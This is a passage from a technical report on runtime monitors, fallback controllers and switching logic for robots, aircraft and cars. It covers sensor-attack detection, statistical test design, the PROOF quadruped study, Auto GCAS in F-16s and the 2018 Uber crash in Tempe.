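A second sensor limits how long an attacker can keep pulling the position estimate without raising an alarm. Suppose the laser scanner also measures the robot's sideways position, with the same 5 mm of noise. The difference between the two readings then has a standard deviation of about 7 mm, and an alarm at 34 mm gives one false alarm per shift. An attacker who controls only the camera has to report increasingly false positions to keep pulling the estimate. At 5 cm/s, a drift that the CUSUM alone would never detect, the gap between the readings reaches 34 mm in about 0.6 seconds.

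Comparing two sensors works only if the attacker cannot falsify both together. One intrusion may compromise two cameras that share a network cable or software. Franzmeyer and colleagues cite physical attacks on cameras, lidar and systems that fuse the two, so different types of sensor are not necessarily independent.

When two sensors disagree, the disagreement alone doesn't show which one is wrong. Bonczek and colleagues cite a method that reconstructs the true state as long as attackers control fewer than half of the sensors, so tolerating one compromised sensor requires at least three in total.

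One method transforms the sensor outputs with a code the attacker doesn't know, which makes falsified data easier to detect. Such methods protect readings on their way from the sensor to the estimator. They don't protect against a false object placed in front of a camera, because the sensor encodes the misleading reading as it would any other.

An attacker may also alter commands on their way to the motors instead of tampering with the sensors. *Balancing detectability and performance of attacks on the control channel* (2021) studies this case, in which the victim cannot measure the altered command. A robot that independently measures its own motion can at least compare that motion with its controller's commands.

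### Absolute references and margins

An absolute reference fixes the robot's position without relying on earlier estimates. Suppose the warehouse puts a coded marker on the floor every 10 m, which a separate downward-facing reader scans as the robot passes. At 2 m/s the robot passes one every five seconds, or 100 readings. By the formula above, an undetected attack on the camera can move the estimate by at most

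0.5 × (100 × 5 mm + 60 mm) = 28 cm

before the next marker corrects it. The 0.5 m margin is then large enough, with 22 cm left for other errors. The correction also exposes the attack, since a jump of 28 cm is far outside normal noise.

Driving more slowly weakens this protection. At 1 m/s the robot takes ten seconds between markers, and the permitted error grows to 53 cm, which is more than the margin. The limit should therefore apply to the time since the last marker. If the robot has not found another marker about eight seconds after the last one, it should start braking. This allows for 0.1 s to switch and one second to brake.

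Without a reference that resets the error, no practical margin is large enough, because a drift of just 5 cm/s adds up to 1.4 km over an eight-hour shift. Ghafouri and Koutsoukos can size their margins because a car spends only a short time at an intersection. They assume that an attack on a car's position readings lasts no longer than the slowest possible crossing, and that its position reading on arrival is genuine.

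Their controller relies on the assumption that two readings taken a time T apart cannot both be false, so the car is either where the current reading puts it or somewhere it could have reached from where the older reading put it. The controller keeps both possibilities, narrows them down using its earlier estimates, and permits only speeds that avoid a collision in every remaining case. If the CUSUM raises an alarm, a fail-safe controller or human drivers take over.

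Ghafouri and Koutsoukos point out that a higher CUSUM threshold enlarges the set of positions the controller has to consider, so cars must wait more often. Raising the threshold to avoid false alarms therefore slows traffic even when nobody attacks. The assumption that attackers cannot falsify cars' arrivals is just as important. An attacker who could do so could invent cars or hide real ones, and no margin around a reported position protects a car that the controller does not know about. They consider the assumption reasonable because the intersection can detect approaching cars by means other than the cars' own sensors.

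## Testing the monitor, switch and fallback together

A detector can tell anomalous readings from normal ones almost perfectly and still leave the robot unsafe. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) found in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that very good results at detecting unfamiliar images can give a false impression of safety. Comparing monitors on that task also did not show which one was best at catching a model's errors.

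Interventions can do harm even when the detector is accurate. Landeg and Tambe (2026), in *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack*, tested a system that predicts when a robot arm is going to fail, moves the arm back along its recent path, and lets it try again. Suppose the arm normally succeeds in a share S of attempts and fails in a share F. If the system rescues a fraction c of the failures but spoils a fraction b of the successes, the success rate changes by

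cF − bS

On one group of simulated tasks, the robot model π0.5 succeeded 124 times for every failure, so the system would lower the success rate if it spoiled 1% of the successes, even if it rescued every failure. On a harder group, where a smaller model succeeded in 61% of attempts, the system raised the success rate by 7.4 percentage points.

### A test procedure

To find out whether a monitor makes the warehouse robot safer, a developer has to let the robot act on the faulty readings:

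1. Draw the route, the starting position and people's movements at random. Draw a fault as well, including its type, severity, duration and starting time. Leave some runs without a fault to measure needless stops.
2. Inject the fault while the robot drives. Send the altered readings to every component that uses the sensor, including the fallback if it does.
3. Judge safety from the true positions, which a simulator or an external tracking system can provide. The robot's own estimates may be wrong.
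4. Repeat each run with the same random draws for every version of the system under comparison.

Starting the fault at a random time matters because a fault that always begins in an empty aisle never tests the fallback near a person. Repeating the same scenarios reduces the effect of chance on the results. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* describes simulation studies that repeat the same scenarios with and without the monitor, so researchers can count the accidents it prevents and its unnecessary interventions.

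For each run, the developer should record whether the robot broke its limit, its accumulated cost, its task reward and its time in fallback. A run with ten frames inside a person's zone counts as one violation, the same as a run with one frame, but has ten times the cost. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore reports both the share of episodes that exceed the cost budget and the average excess. In one of its environments, the method with the lower average cost (4.08 against 5.55) had a slightly higher average excess (2.23 against 2.17).

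The developer should also separately count violations that occur after the switch. A violation without an alarm is a detector failure, but one that follows an alarm may result from a late alarm, a slow switch or a poor fallback.

The results are hard to interpret without baselines. Suppose a developer tests the warehouse robot in 1,000 runs and gets these figures:

| Version | Runs with a violation | Deliveries per run | Time in fallback |
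| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never switch | 200 | 10.0 | 0% |
| Always use the fallback | 10 | 2.0 | 100% |
| Switch at random, equally often | 143 | 7.6 | 30% |
| Monitor under test | 50 | 7.6 | 30% |
| Perfect detector | 30 | 9.6 | 5% |

The monitor prevents 150 violations, but random switching prevents 57 because the robot spends 30% of its time driving cautiously. Only the other 93 are due to detection. For a fair comparison, the developer can shuffle the alarm times from the monitor's log between runs, so that the fallback is active equally often and for equally long in both versions.

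Even with the perfect detector, which raises an alarm the moment the fault begins, the robot still has 30 violations. A better detector could prevent at most 20 of the 50 that remain with the monitor. Because the robot has only 10 violations when it uses the fallback throughout, most of those 30 probably come from switching to the fallback at speed or close to people. Keeping a wider margin during normal driving, as Fallback-Safe MPC does, would address those.

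Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, define three measures for comparisons like this. The safety gain is the improvement over the same system without a monitor, here 0.15 fewer violations per run. It is negative when the fallback causes more harm than it prevents. The residual hazard is how far the monitored system falls short of one with perfect perception. If a robot with perfect perception never entered a zone, the residual hazard here would be 0.05 violations per run. The availability cost is the loss of task performance, here 2.4 deliveries per run.

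*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) applies these measures to a vision model for landing aircraft, which made errors on about 20% of test images. Together, the monitors correctly rejected about half of the sources of error, with an availability cost of about 0.3. These figures are for decisions about images, so they don't show how many landings the monitors would have saved.

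### How many trials are enough

If a system fails with probability p in each independent trial, the probability that it completes n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. After n trials with no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this probability 5%. For more than about 20 trials, this bound is close to 3/n.

| Trials without a failure | Failure rate the result still allows |
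| --- | --- |
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |

A 3% failure rate can be far too high. If 50 warehouse robots work around the clock and each has a sensor fault every 100 hours, the fleet has 12 faults a day. If 3% of those faults lead to a violation, a robot enters somebody's zone about every three days. To support a claim of at most one violation a year, testers would need to run about 13,000 trials with a fault in each and no violations.

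The trials must also be independent and include the event in question. Frames from one run are not independent trials, and neither are repetitions of one route under the same lights. Runs without a fault provide little evidence about what happens after one. Sinha and colleagues observed no violations in 900 taxiing runs, but only about 300 included a disturbance, so the failure rate per disturbance could still be about 1%.

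Testing several conditions requires more trials, because one condition may look safe by luck. *CORE-RL* (2026) tested agents under nine combinations of observation and action noise, with 10,000 episodes for each, and widened its confidence bounds to cover all nine at once. With 100 clean trials per combination, the same correction would raise the upper limit from 3% to about 5%.

Developers also need to test a tuned system on trials they didn't use for tuning. Landeg and Tambe chose their settings using three sets of random starting conditions and evaluated them on five, including those three. π0.5's success rate on the hardest tasks rose by 1.6 percentage points across all five sets, but by only 0.7 points on the two not used for tuning.

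### A quadruped that can walk without its camera

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *PROOF*, tested a monitor, switch and fallback together on the Unitree Go2, a 15 kg four-legged robot with one forward-facing depth camera. When the depth images look unreliable, the robot ignores them and walks using only its joint positions, rotation and sense of which way is down.

The robot learns this in two stages. In simulation, a "teacher" network learns to walk with an exact map of the ground. On ordinary terrain, the training software randomly hides the map, so the teacher also learns a blind gait. A "student" network then learns to copy the teacher using depth images. The software corrupts these images in bursts of 0.1 to 5 seconds, during which the student has to copy the blind gait.

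The student also learns a score between 0 and 1 for how far to trust the image. A gate closes when this score falls below 0.5 and reopens only when it reaches 0.8, which is a form of hysteresis. The action is

a = π(b, g × v)

where b stands for the features from body sensing, v for those from the camera, and g is 1 when the gate is open and 0 when it is closed. The gate never lets part of the visual signal through, because the teacher only learned to walk with the full signal or none. Unlike in a Simplex design, the fallback is part of the same unverified network.

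Wang and colleagues ran 100 simulated episodes per terrain with strong image corruption, and counted an episode as a success if the robot crossed the terrain:

| Terrain | No trained fallback | Trained fallback, no gate | PROOF |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rough ground | 0% | 96% | 100% |
| Uphill | 0% | 79% | 99% |
| Downhill | 0% | 84% | 100% |
| Up stairs | 0% | 73% | 95% |
| Down stairs | 0% | 91% | 100% |

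Most of the benefit comes from the fallback. A robot that had never learned to walk blind failed every time, while one that had learned it but had no gate succeeded in 73% to 96% of episodes. The gate adds between 4 and 22 percentage points. The 4-point gain on rough ground is weak evidence by itself that the gate helps, because if it made no difference there, all four failures would still occur in the version without it about 6% of the time. The gains on slopes and up stairs are too large to plausibly be due to chance.

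The true failure rate could be as high as 3% wherever the score was perfect, and as high as about 10% for climbing stairs, where there were five failures. These limits apply only to corruption like that in the test, which used stronger versions of the three training patterns: blocked images, large rectangles and random noise.

Wang and colleagues also tested the gate on patterns it had not seen in training, stripes and ellipses that resemble reflections. Its AUROC was 0.995, but at a threshold of 0.5 it missed 24% of the corrupted steps, compared with 3% for familiar patterns. The score still ranked the images well, but the threshold was poorly placed for the new patterns. The danger depends on how the misses are distributed. They might be harmless if the gate only closes slightly late on each corruption, but the robot could fall if the gate never closes on certain stripes.

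The physical trials covered six kinds of corruption on flat ground and on stairs, at commanded speeds of 0, 0.5 and 1 m/s. With five trials per combination, there were 180 in total. The robot failed in seven, all of them on stairs while it was supposed to be moving:

| Corruption | Failures at 0.5 m/s | Failures at 1 m/s |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Motion blur | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Reflection from a waving mirror | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
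| Overexposure from a flashlight | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Covered camera, missing depth data or added noise | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |

The overall success rate was 96%, but five of the ten trials with motion blur on stairs failed while the robot was moving. The blur was a running average of recent depth images, so the robot received a picture that lagged behind its surroundings but still looked fairly normal. This resembles a delay, which every detector in OOD-RL-Bench handled poorly. Wang and colleagues left some of the hardest faults, including longer camera delays and large calibration errors, out of the hardware trials.

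PROOF is good evidence that a learned fallback can keep a real robot walking after its camera fails. It is weaker evidence about the switch because the study has no comparison with random switching or a perfect detector. The robot also had no explicit cost limit, so the success rates don't measure how dangerously it moved while crossing.

### Measuring constraint cost in a power network

*Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (Zhang, 2026) tests a constrained agent with a fallback. The agent controls a simulated local electricity network with 907 connection points, 102 generators, 13 batteries and 51 solar units. Its reward is the negative of the operating cost. It incurs a separate constraint cost when voltages leave their permitted range, when lines or transformers carry too much power, or when the power-flow calculation finds no solution. Training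 applies a multiplier to this constraint cost, as in the constrained training described at the start.

The monitor scores ensemble disagreement, here between networks that each predict a whole distribution of future returns for the agent's proposed action. Let P₁, …, P_B be these distributions and P̄ their average. The anomaly score is

z = (1/B) Σ W(Pᵢ, P̄)²

where W, the Wasserstein distance, measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. The fallback is an optimisation program that looks for the cheapest action within the network's limits at the current step.

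Zhang compared the score with standard novelty detectors on two tasks: telling unfamiliar episodes from normal ones, and ranking unfamiliar episodes by how much more constraint cost the agent incurred than a reference controller. A rank correlation of 1 means a perfect ranking, and 0 means no relationship.

| Score | AUROC for unfamiliar episodes | Rank correlation with extra constraint cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
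| Ensemble disagreement | 0.971 to 0.986 | 0.46 |
| Density estimate | 0.977 | 0.11 |
| Distance to nearest neighbours | 0.976 | 0.09 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.967 | 0.08 |
| Gaussian mixture | 0.973 | 0.04 |

All five scores have nearly the same AUROC, but only ensemble disagreement is much help in predicting which episodes will be costly. A designer who looked only at AUROC would have no reason to prefer it.

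To set the threshold, Zhang collected calibration states in which the agent had done much worse than the reference controller, and chose a score that a given share of them would fall below. A permitted miss rate of 10% therefore sends about 90% of these harmful states to the fallback. Zhang then ran the complete loop:

| Permitted miss rate | Episodes that used the fallback | Critical cost gap removed |
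| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 75.8% | 94.0% |
| 20% | 61.5% | 88.0% |

The critical cost gap is the extra constraint cost in the harmful states. At the 10% setting, the fallback also removed 90.7% of the corresponding reward gap.

Closing 94.0% of the gap is less impressive given that the monitor switched to the fallback in 75.8% of episodes. Zhang reports no random-switching baseline, but a rough estimate is possible. If the fallback controlled whole episodes and closed the gap completely in each, switching in a random 75.8% of episodes would close 75.8% of the gap on average. Random switching would then leave 24% of the gap, compared with 6% for the monitor. At the 20% setting, it would leave 38.5%, compared with 12%. By this estimate, the monitor does select harmful episodes, since random switching would leave three to four times as much of the gap.

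The combined system still hands three out of four episodes to the fallback, an optimisation program. The agent's main advantage is that it acts faster than this program, so the operator loses much of that advantage. Moving to the 20% setting reduces the use of the fallback by about a fifth but doubles the remaining cost gap.

The results also don't transfer directly to a robot with a broken sensor. Zhang calibrated the threshold on unusual demand, prices and solar output, which are real changes that working instruments measure correctly. The fallback reads the same measurements as the agent, so if an attacker falsified them, the fallback could work correctly and still compute an action for the wrong state.

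### Switching on small racing cars

*An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (Musau, Hamilton and colleagues, 2022) tested a state monitor on one-tenth-scale cars. Twenty times a second, the monitor calculates every position the car could reach in the next second if it held its current command. The fallback takes over if any of these positions overlaps a wall, an obstacle or the predicted path of another car. The primary controller regains control only after its commands have passed the check for 1.5 seconds.

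The fallback steers towards open space at up to 0.3 m/s and stops when an obstacle is less than 0.5 m away. Musau and colleagues did not verify it, because they wanted to study the switch. They tried three primary controllers in simulation, at three speeds, with and without obstacles, and with different numbers of cars. Each combination had five one-minute runs. Adding up their results gives these totals:

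| Primary controller | Runs with a collision, never switching | Runs with a collision, with the monitor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Follows a fixed path | 34 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| Neural network that steers from camera images | 41 of 60 | 12 of 60 |
| Steers towards the largest gap | 6 of 60 | 10 of 60 |

The monitor worked very well with the path follower. It also prevented most of the neural network's collisions without analysing the network, which had been trained on a track without obstacles. Musau and colleagues write that collisions fell with the gap follower too, but their figures show an increase. With the monitor running, the gap follower had ten collisions, all at 0.5 m/s with the smaller number of cars, a setting in which it never crashed without the monitor.

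The monitor approved less than 18% of the gap follower's commands in those runs, so the fallback must have driven most of the time. The collisions may have happened because the other cars, which travelled at 0.5 m/s, ran into a slower car. A separate count of collisions after the switch would have helped to settle this. In later tests, a longer prediction removed every collision but greatly increased the use of the fallback. A car that always used the fallback would have been a useful comparison.

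Uncertainty also increased the use of the fallback. The neural network controlled the simulated car 80% of the time when the car's position and physical properties were known exactly. This share fell to 38% when the monitor had to allow for errors of 45% in the physical properties, and to 1.6% when the car also had to estimate its position.

The trials on physical cars mainly show that a small, cheap onboard computer can usually run the check in time. The average calculation took about 10 ms of the 25 ms allowed for each check. At 1 m/s, the monitor missed 0.03% of its deadlines, or about one every three minutes. The collision rates come entirely from simulation, and the check assumed that the other cars' positions were known.

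### Few tests involve explicit cost limits

Published tests seldom combine an agent trained with an explicit cost limit, a fallback triggered by anomalous readings, and a measurement of the cost afterwards. Zhang's study combines all three, but only in a simulated power network.

Several others cover part of the combination. *CORE-RL* includes agents with cost limits and measures how often they fail when their observations are noisy, but it evaluates the agents themselves. *Physical AI* describes similar tests of SafeVLA, some on real robots. In *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), when a proposed action fails a safety check, a fallback picks the candidate action with the lowest predicted cost, but the method does not check the observations themselves.

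*From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides the total cost budget into per-step limits and replaces any action that would exceed the current limit. It proves that the total cost then stays within the budget, assuming that every state the agent meets has a fallback action within the limit. A sensor fault threatens this assumption because the agent may no longer be able to tell which actions are within the limit.

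Physical tests of anomaly-triggered recovery tend to measure task success. In *Reliable Robotic Task Execution in the Face of Anomalies* (2025), a robot had to reach for a door handle while researchers introduced various anomalies. It succeeded in none of 20 trials without detection and recovery, and in 15 of 20 with them. The recovery methods included waiting a few seconds for an obstruction to clear and returning to a different starting position. The improvement is far too large to be chance, but five failures in 20 trials are still consistent with a true failure rate as high as about 46%. The count of successful reaches also doesn't record what else the arm touched on the way.

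## Nuisance alarms and late interventions in aircraft and cars

Simulated tests don't show whether people will leave a monitor switched on. Fighter pilots ignored or disabled several warning systems that might have saved them, and Uber's engineers delayed their car's emergency braking because they expected the car to react to hazards that weren't there. Both cases involve state monitors, which assume the observations are correct.

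### How Auto GCAS recovers an F-16

In May 2016, a student pilot flying an F-16 over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g. Hobbs and colleagues recount that the aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds while the instructor shouted over the radio for the student to recover. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then rolled the aircraft level and pulled it up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

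Auto GCAS resembles a Simplex design in which the pilot is the primary controller. The US Air Force began to install it in autumn 2014, and it contains no machine learning. Air Force Magazine and a set of NASA slides, Skoog, in *Flight Testing ACAT/FRRP*, describe how it works:

1. Before take-off, the pilot loads a digital map of terrain heights. In flight, GPS and inertial navigation locate the aircraft on this map.
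2. The software scans the terrain ahead and keeps the highest point at each distance, which gives a simple profile of the ground.
3. It predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it began to recover now. The path includes a short delay, a roll to wings level, a 5 g pull and a climb.
4. If this path would come too close to the profile, after allowing for errors in both, the autopilot flies the recovery and then returns control to the pilot.

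The check is similar to the warehouse robot's, but with a pull-up instead of braking. It depends on the time left to act, because a fixed minimum altitude would be too low for a steep, fast dive and needlessly high for level flight. The F-22's designers nevertheless chose a preset altitude and left out the terrain scan.

### Why avoiding nuisance ranked above preventing crashes

Auto GCAS has three requirements, which Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery* lists in order of priority:

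1. **Do no harm.** The system must not cause a loss of control, exceed the limits of the aircraft or pilot, or put either in danger.
2. **Do not interfere.** Pilots must be able to fly low, attack ground targets, manoeuvre in combat and fly in close formation without interruption.
3. **Prevent collisions.** The system must automatically steer the aircraft away from the ground.

The F-16's earlier warning systems help explain why a system for preventing crashes ranks that goal last. The aircraft had already had six manual warning systems, and the accident rate per flight hour had not changed. Amy Burns, who managed the collision avoidance programme at the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), told Air Force Magazine that the warnings could not help a pilot who was unconscious or unable to recover the aircraft. The warnings also often came too early, which annoyed pilots so much that they ignored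 them or switched the systems off.

Whitcomb, Processor and colleagues (2011), in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test*, state that preventing nuisance warnings has a higher priority than recovering the aircraft. This priority can make sense even if saving lives is the only goal. If a system prevents 98% of crashes while it is on, but pilots switch it off for half of their flying, it prevents only 49% overall. A less sensitive system that prevents 80% and stays on would prevent far more crashes. Trust may also be hard to regain. Hobbs and Li (2023), in *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*, cite a pilot who expected pilots to turn the automation off after it made a single mistake.

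To avoid nuisance activations, the designers had to find out when pilots would recover by themselves. They asked pilots to fly towards the ground at many dive and bank angles, and found that pilots didn't want to get closer than about 1.5 seconds from the ground. So they designed Auto GCAS to act when only 0.25 to 0.8 seconds of reaction time remain. A pilot who is awake and paying attention will normally have pulled up by then, so an activation is strong evidence that something is wrong.

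Acting so late leaves little room for error. At 400 knots, an F-16 covers about 50 m in 0.25 seconds and 165 m in 0.8 seconds. The test team approached these margins gradually. They simulated every run before flying it. In flight, they started with at least four seconds of reaction time, then reduced it to three, two and 1.5 seconds, stopping earlier if the crew became uncomfortable.

They also flew low to look for needless activations. Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFRL concludes automatic ground collision avoidance flight testing* quotes a Lockheed engineer on the final test flight, who described seeing dirt kicked up from the desert floor while the system stayed inactive. Airman Magazine reports 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure in these tests. If the recoveries were independent, the true failure rate under the same conditions would probably be below 0.2%.

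More accurate trajectory prediction can prevent more crashes while causing fewer needless activations. Edwards Air Force Base's *Keeping the warfighter safe* describes later changes to the predicted trajectories, recovery manoeuvres and altitude buffers that were meant to do both.

### The number of pilots saved

The most recent count is at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. The head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli subsidiary gave this figure when announcing that Israel's F-16s would receive the system, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* lists the same numbers, as did Hobbs and Li in November 2023. An undated government page, AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, lists 12 pilots and 11 aircraft.

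The published total has therefore not risen in three years, either because there were no further saves or because nobody has updated the figure. It grew faster earlier, reaching 11 pilots and 10 aircraft saved by July 2020, according to AFRL.

These saves are unusually strong evidence that a runtime monitor works outside the laboratory. Some were recorded on cockpit video, and it is fairly clear that an unconscious pilot in a steep dive would have crashed. But the saves don't show how often Auto GCAS intervened needlessly or failed to prevent a crash.

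### Auto GCAS depends on trusted navigation

Auto GCAS calculates where the ground should be from the aircraft's position and a stored map, rather than detecting it with its own sensor, so an incorrect position makes it use the wrong terrain. On a 30-degree mountainside, a horizontal error of 100 m changes the expected height of the ground by about 58 m. The flight tests measured how much the navigation, the map and the autopilot each contributed to the total error.

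The system also checks its data, and a failed check blocks the recovery. This rule follows from the first requirement, which Skoog explains as manoeuvring the aircraft only if it is reasonably certain that this won't make the situation worse. The drawback is that the pilot loses protection if the navigation fails, and might lose consciousness on that same flight.

### A light-aircraft version that intervenes too often

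NASA has developed a similar system for smaller aircraft. Hook, Urban and colleagues (2025) tested it on a simulated Cessna 172 in *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System Within NASA's Expandable Vehicle Autonomy*, a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration. The system prevented a collision in 98.5% of more than 60,000 randomly generated conditions. Many of the failures happened at very low speed in steep mountains.

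They then replayed 8,241 recorded flights from early 2021, totalling 3,377 hours, to find out how often the system would have intervened in ordinary flying. It would have activated 6,757 times, or about twice an hour, and about 34% of flights had at least one unneeded activation. Most activations were close to a runway, where an aircraft is supposed to approach the ground. A pilot practising repeated landings could trigger one on every circuit.

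The software already suppressed activations inside a rectangle around each known runway to prevent this. In the recordings from March 2021, suppression raised the share of flights without an activation from 40% to 66% and cut the number of activations from 3,482 to 1,819. Many of the remaining activations occurred just outside the rectangles. Hook and colleagues suggest suppressing activations within a set distance of an airstrip instead. This would further reduce nuisance activations but leave more of the approach unprotected.

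Bad observations caused some of the false alarms. GPS noise made some aircraft appear to leave the runway while taking off or landing, which turned the suppression off. In less than 1% of the replays, the recorded altitude dropped almost to zero within seconds. A state monitor that uses this reading will predict an imminent crash. An observation monitor could reject the reading, because a Cessna cannot descend that fast.

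The replay probably doesn't give the exact rate a pilot would experience. Hook and colleagues had to reconstruct the bank angle and other values from transponder data, which is less complete than data from an aircraft's own instruments. A few activations were also justified, such as those during practice emergency landings. But most of the simulated recoveries left a comfortable gap above the terrain, which supports the conclusion that the system acts too early. *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions* (2025) argues that research in this field has paid too little attention to nuisance, and proposes a safety filter that adapts to the aircraft's flight parameters.

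### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a modified Volvo that drove itself under the supervision of one operator. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds from its recorded data in NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

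| Seconds before impact | Speed | Classification | Prediction and response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | 44 mph | Vehicle | Not on the car's path |
| 5.2 | 45 mph | Unknown object | Stationary, not on the car's path |
| 4.2 | 45 mph | Vehicle | Stationary, not on the car's path |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 45 mph | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Stationary, or moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 45 mph | Bicycle | Stationary, not on the car's path |
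| 2.5 | 45 mph | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 44 mph | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; car plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43 mph | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; emergency recognised, braking suppressed |
| 0.2 | 41 mph | Bicycle | Suppression ends; alert sounds and a gradual slowdown begins |
| 0.02 | 39 mph | – | Operator takes the steering wheel |

The car detected the woman early enough to stop gently. She was 350 feet (107 m) away at 5.6 seconds, and braking at 2 m/s², no harder than the warehouse robot, would have stopped the car in about 98 m. But the software never classified her as a pedestrian, because its design did not allow for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Whenever it reclassified her, it discarded the previous positions it needed to calculate her direction of travel, so it usually treated her as stationary or assumed that she was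 moving along the next lane.

Uber's software could disengage after a sensor or system fault, but it reported no such fault on this trip. The lidar and radar detected a real object, but the software misinterpreted it. A different observation monitor could have counted the repeated changes of classification and slowed the car when they became frequent, although it would have needed testing for false alarms.

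### One second without braking

1.2 seconds before impact, the system detected an emergency, which Uber defined as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s² or changing the braking force faster than a set limit. By design, it then suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard, looked for another path and waited for the operator to act. Uber told the NTSB that it added this delay because false alarms could cause unnecessary extreme manoeuvres.

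This concern was reasonable, since a car that brakes suddenly when the road ahead is clear may be hit from behind. Uber's self-driving test cars had been involved in 37 crashes and incidents in the preceding 18 months, and in 25 of them another vehicle rear-ended the test car. The NTSB does not attribute these crashes to needless braking, but they would have given Uber reason to worry about it.

The car travelled about 19 m during the delay. Even after the delay ended, the car was not designed to brake hard. If it could no longer avoid a collision within its braking limits, it would only sound an alert and slow down gradually, without trying to make the impact less severe.

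The recorded speeds put the car about 22 m from the point of impact when suppression began. This allows a rough estimate of what other responses would have achieved, ignoring the time the brakes need to respond:

| Response at 1.2 seconds | Impact speed |
| --- | --- |
| What happened | 39 mph |
| Increase braking at Uber's limit of 5 m/s³ | 35 mph |
| Brake at 7 m/s² immediately | 18 mph |
| Brake at 9 m/s² immediately, about the most the car could manage there | Stops just short |

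Even without the one-second delay, the limit on how quickly braking could increase would have kept the car from losing much speed before impact.

The car could also have braked while it checked whether the hazard was real. One second of braking at 7 m/s² cuts its speed by about 16 mph. If a driver 20 m behind took 1.5 seconds to react and then braked equally hard, the gap would shrink by about 10 m, but the cars would not collide. Brief braking would have made a false alarm unpleasant instead of dangerous, and a real emergency much less severe.

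After the crash, Uber changed the system to keep an object's history when its classification changes, and to brake as hard as permitted even when braking cannot prevent a collision.

### The operator as fallback

Uber called the operator the primary countermeasure in an emergency. The operator had to watch the road with hands above the wheel and a foot above the brake, and to intervene if a collision was imminent. But the car gave no alert when it suppressed braking. It alerted the operator one second later, 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for anyone to react.

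The operator also looked down at the centre console 23 times in the last three minutes before the crash, and was looking away from the road from six seconds until about one second before impact. A phone account in the operator's name was streaming a television show throughout the trip. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the woman or reduce the impact. It named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision among the contributing factors.

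Uber could have anticipated this weakness. The operator had completed the same route 73 times in self-driving mode, and people pay less attention to automation that nearly always works. In the 11 months to February 2018, the company had caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy, even though it checked the cabin videos infrequently.

The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking was another possible fallback, but it switched off whenever Uber's system drove. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other. The brake module also had no rule for choosing between the two systems' commands, so the car lacked the trusted switch that a Simplex design requires.

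Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements. In the simulations, its system warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and braked 1.4 seconds before it. The system avoided the collision in 17 cases, because the slower car gave her time to walk clear, and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed perfect sensors, so they are better evidence for the value of prompt braking than for how reliably the real system would have detected her. After the crash, Uber kept Volvo's system available during automated driving.

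### Unneeded braking in production cars

Automatic emergency braking in ordinary cars is also a state monitor. It predicts collisions from the objects its sensors report. If one of those objects doesn't exist, the prediction may follow correctly from the sensor data, and the car will still brake on an empty road, which drivers call phantom braking.

In February 2022, the US road safety regulator NHTSA opened an investigation into about 416,000 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars from the 2021 and 2022 model years, after receiving 354 complaints of unexpected braking in nine months. The same month, it opened another into about 1.7 million Hondas after 278 complaints. It upgraded the Honda investigation to an engineering analysis in April 2024 and widened it to about 3 million vehicles. Opening or upgrading an investigation does not mean that NHTSA has found a defect.

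These counts come to one complaint for every 1,200 Teslas and one for every 6,200 Hondas. This fivefold difference may not match the difference in how often the cars brake needlessly, because many drivers never complain and news coverage can prompt others to. Calculating a false alarm rate would require the number of needless activations and the distance driven. To judge whether the system does more good than harm, NHTSA would also need the number of crashes it prevented.

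A similar gap in the data delayed Auto GCAS itself. According to Airman Magazine, the Air Force halted the programme in the 1990s because of an accident study. Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, reviewed that study in 2003 and found that it had no denominators. He added flying hours as the denominator and found that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft happened because the pilot reacted too slowly or was incapacitated, which was the problem Auto GCAS could solve.

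### Slowing down before stopping on the runway

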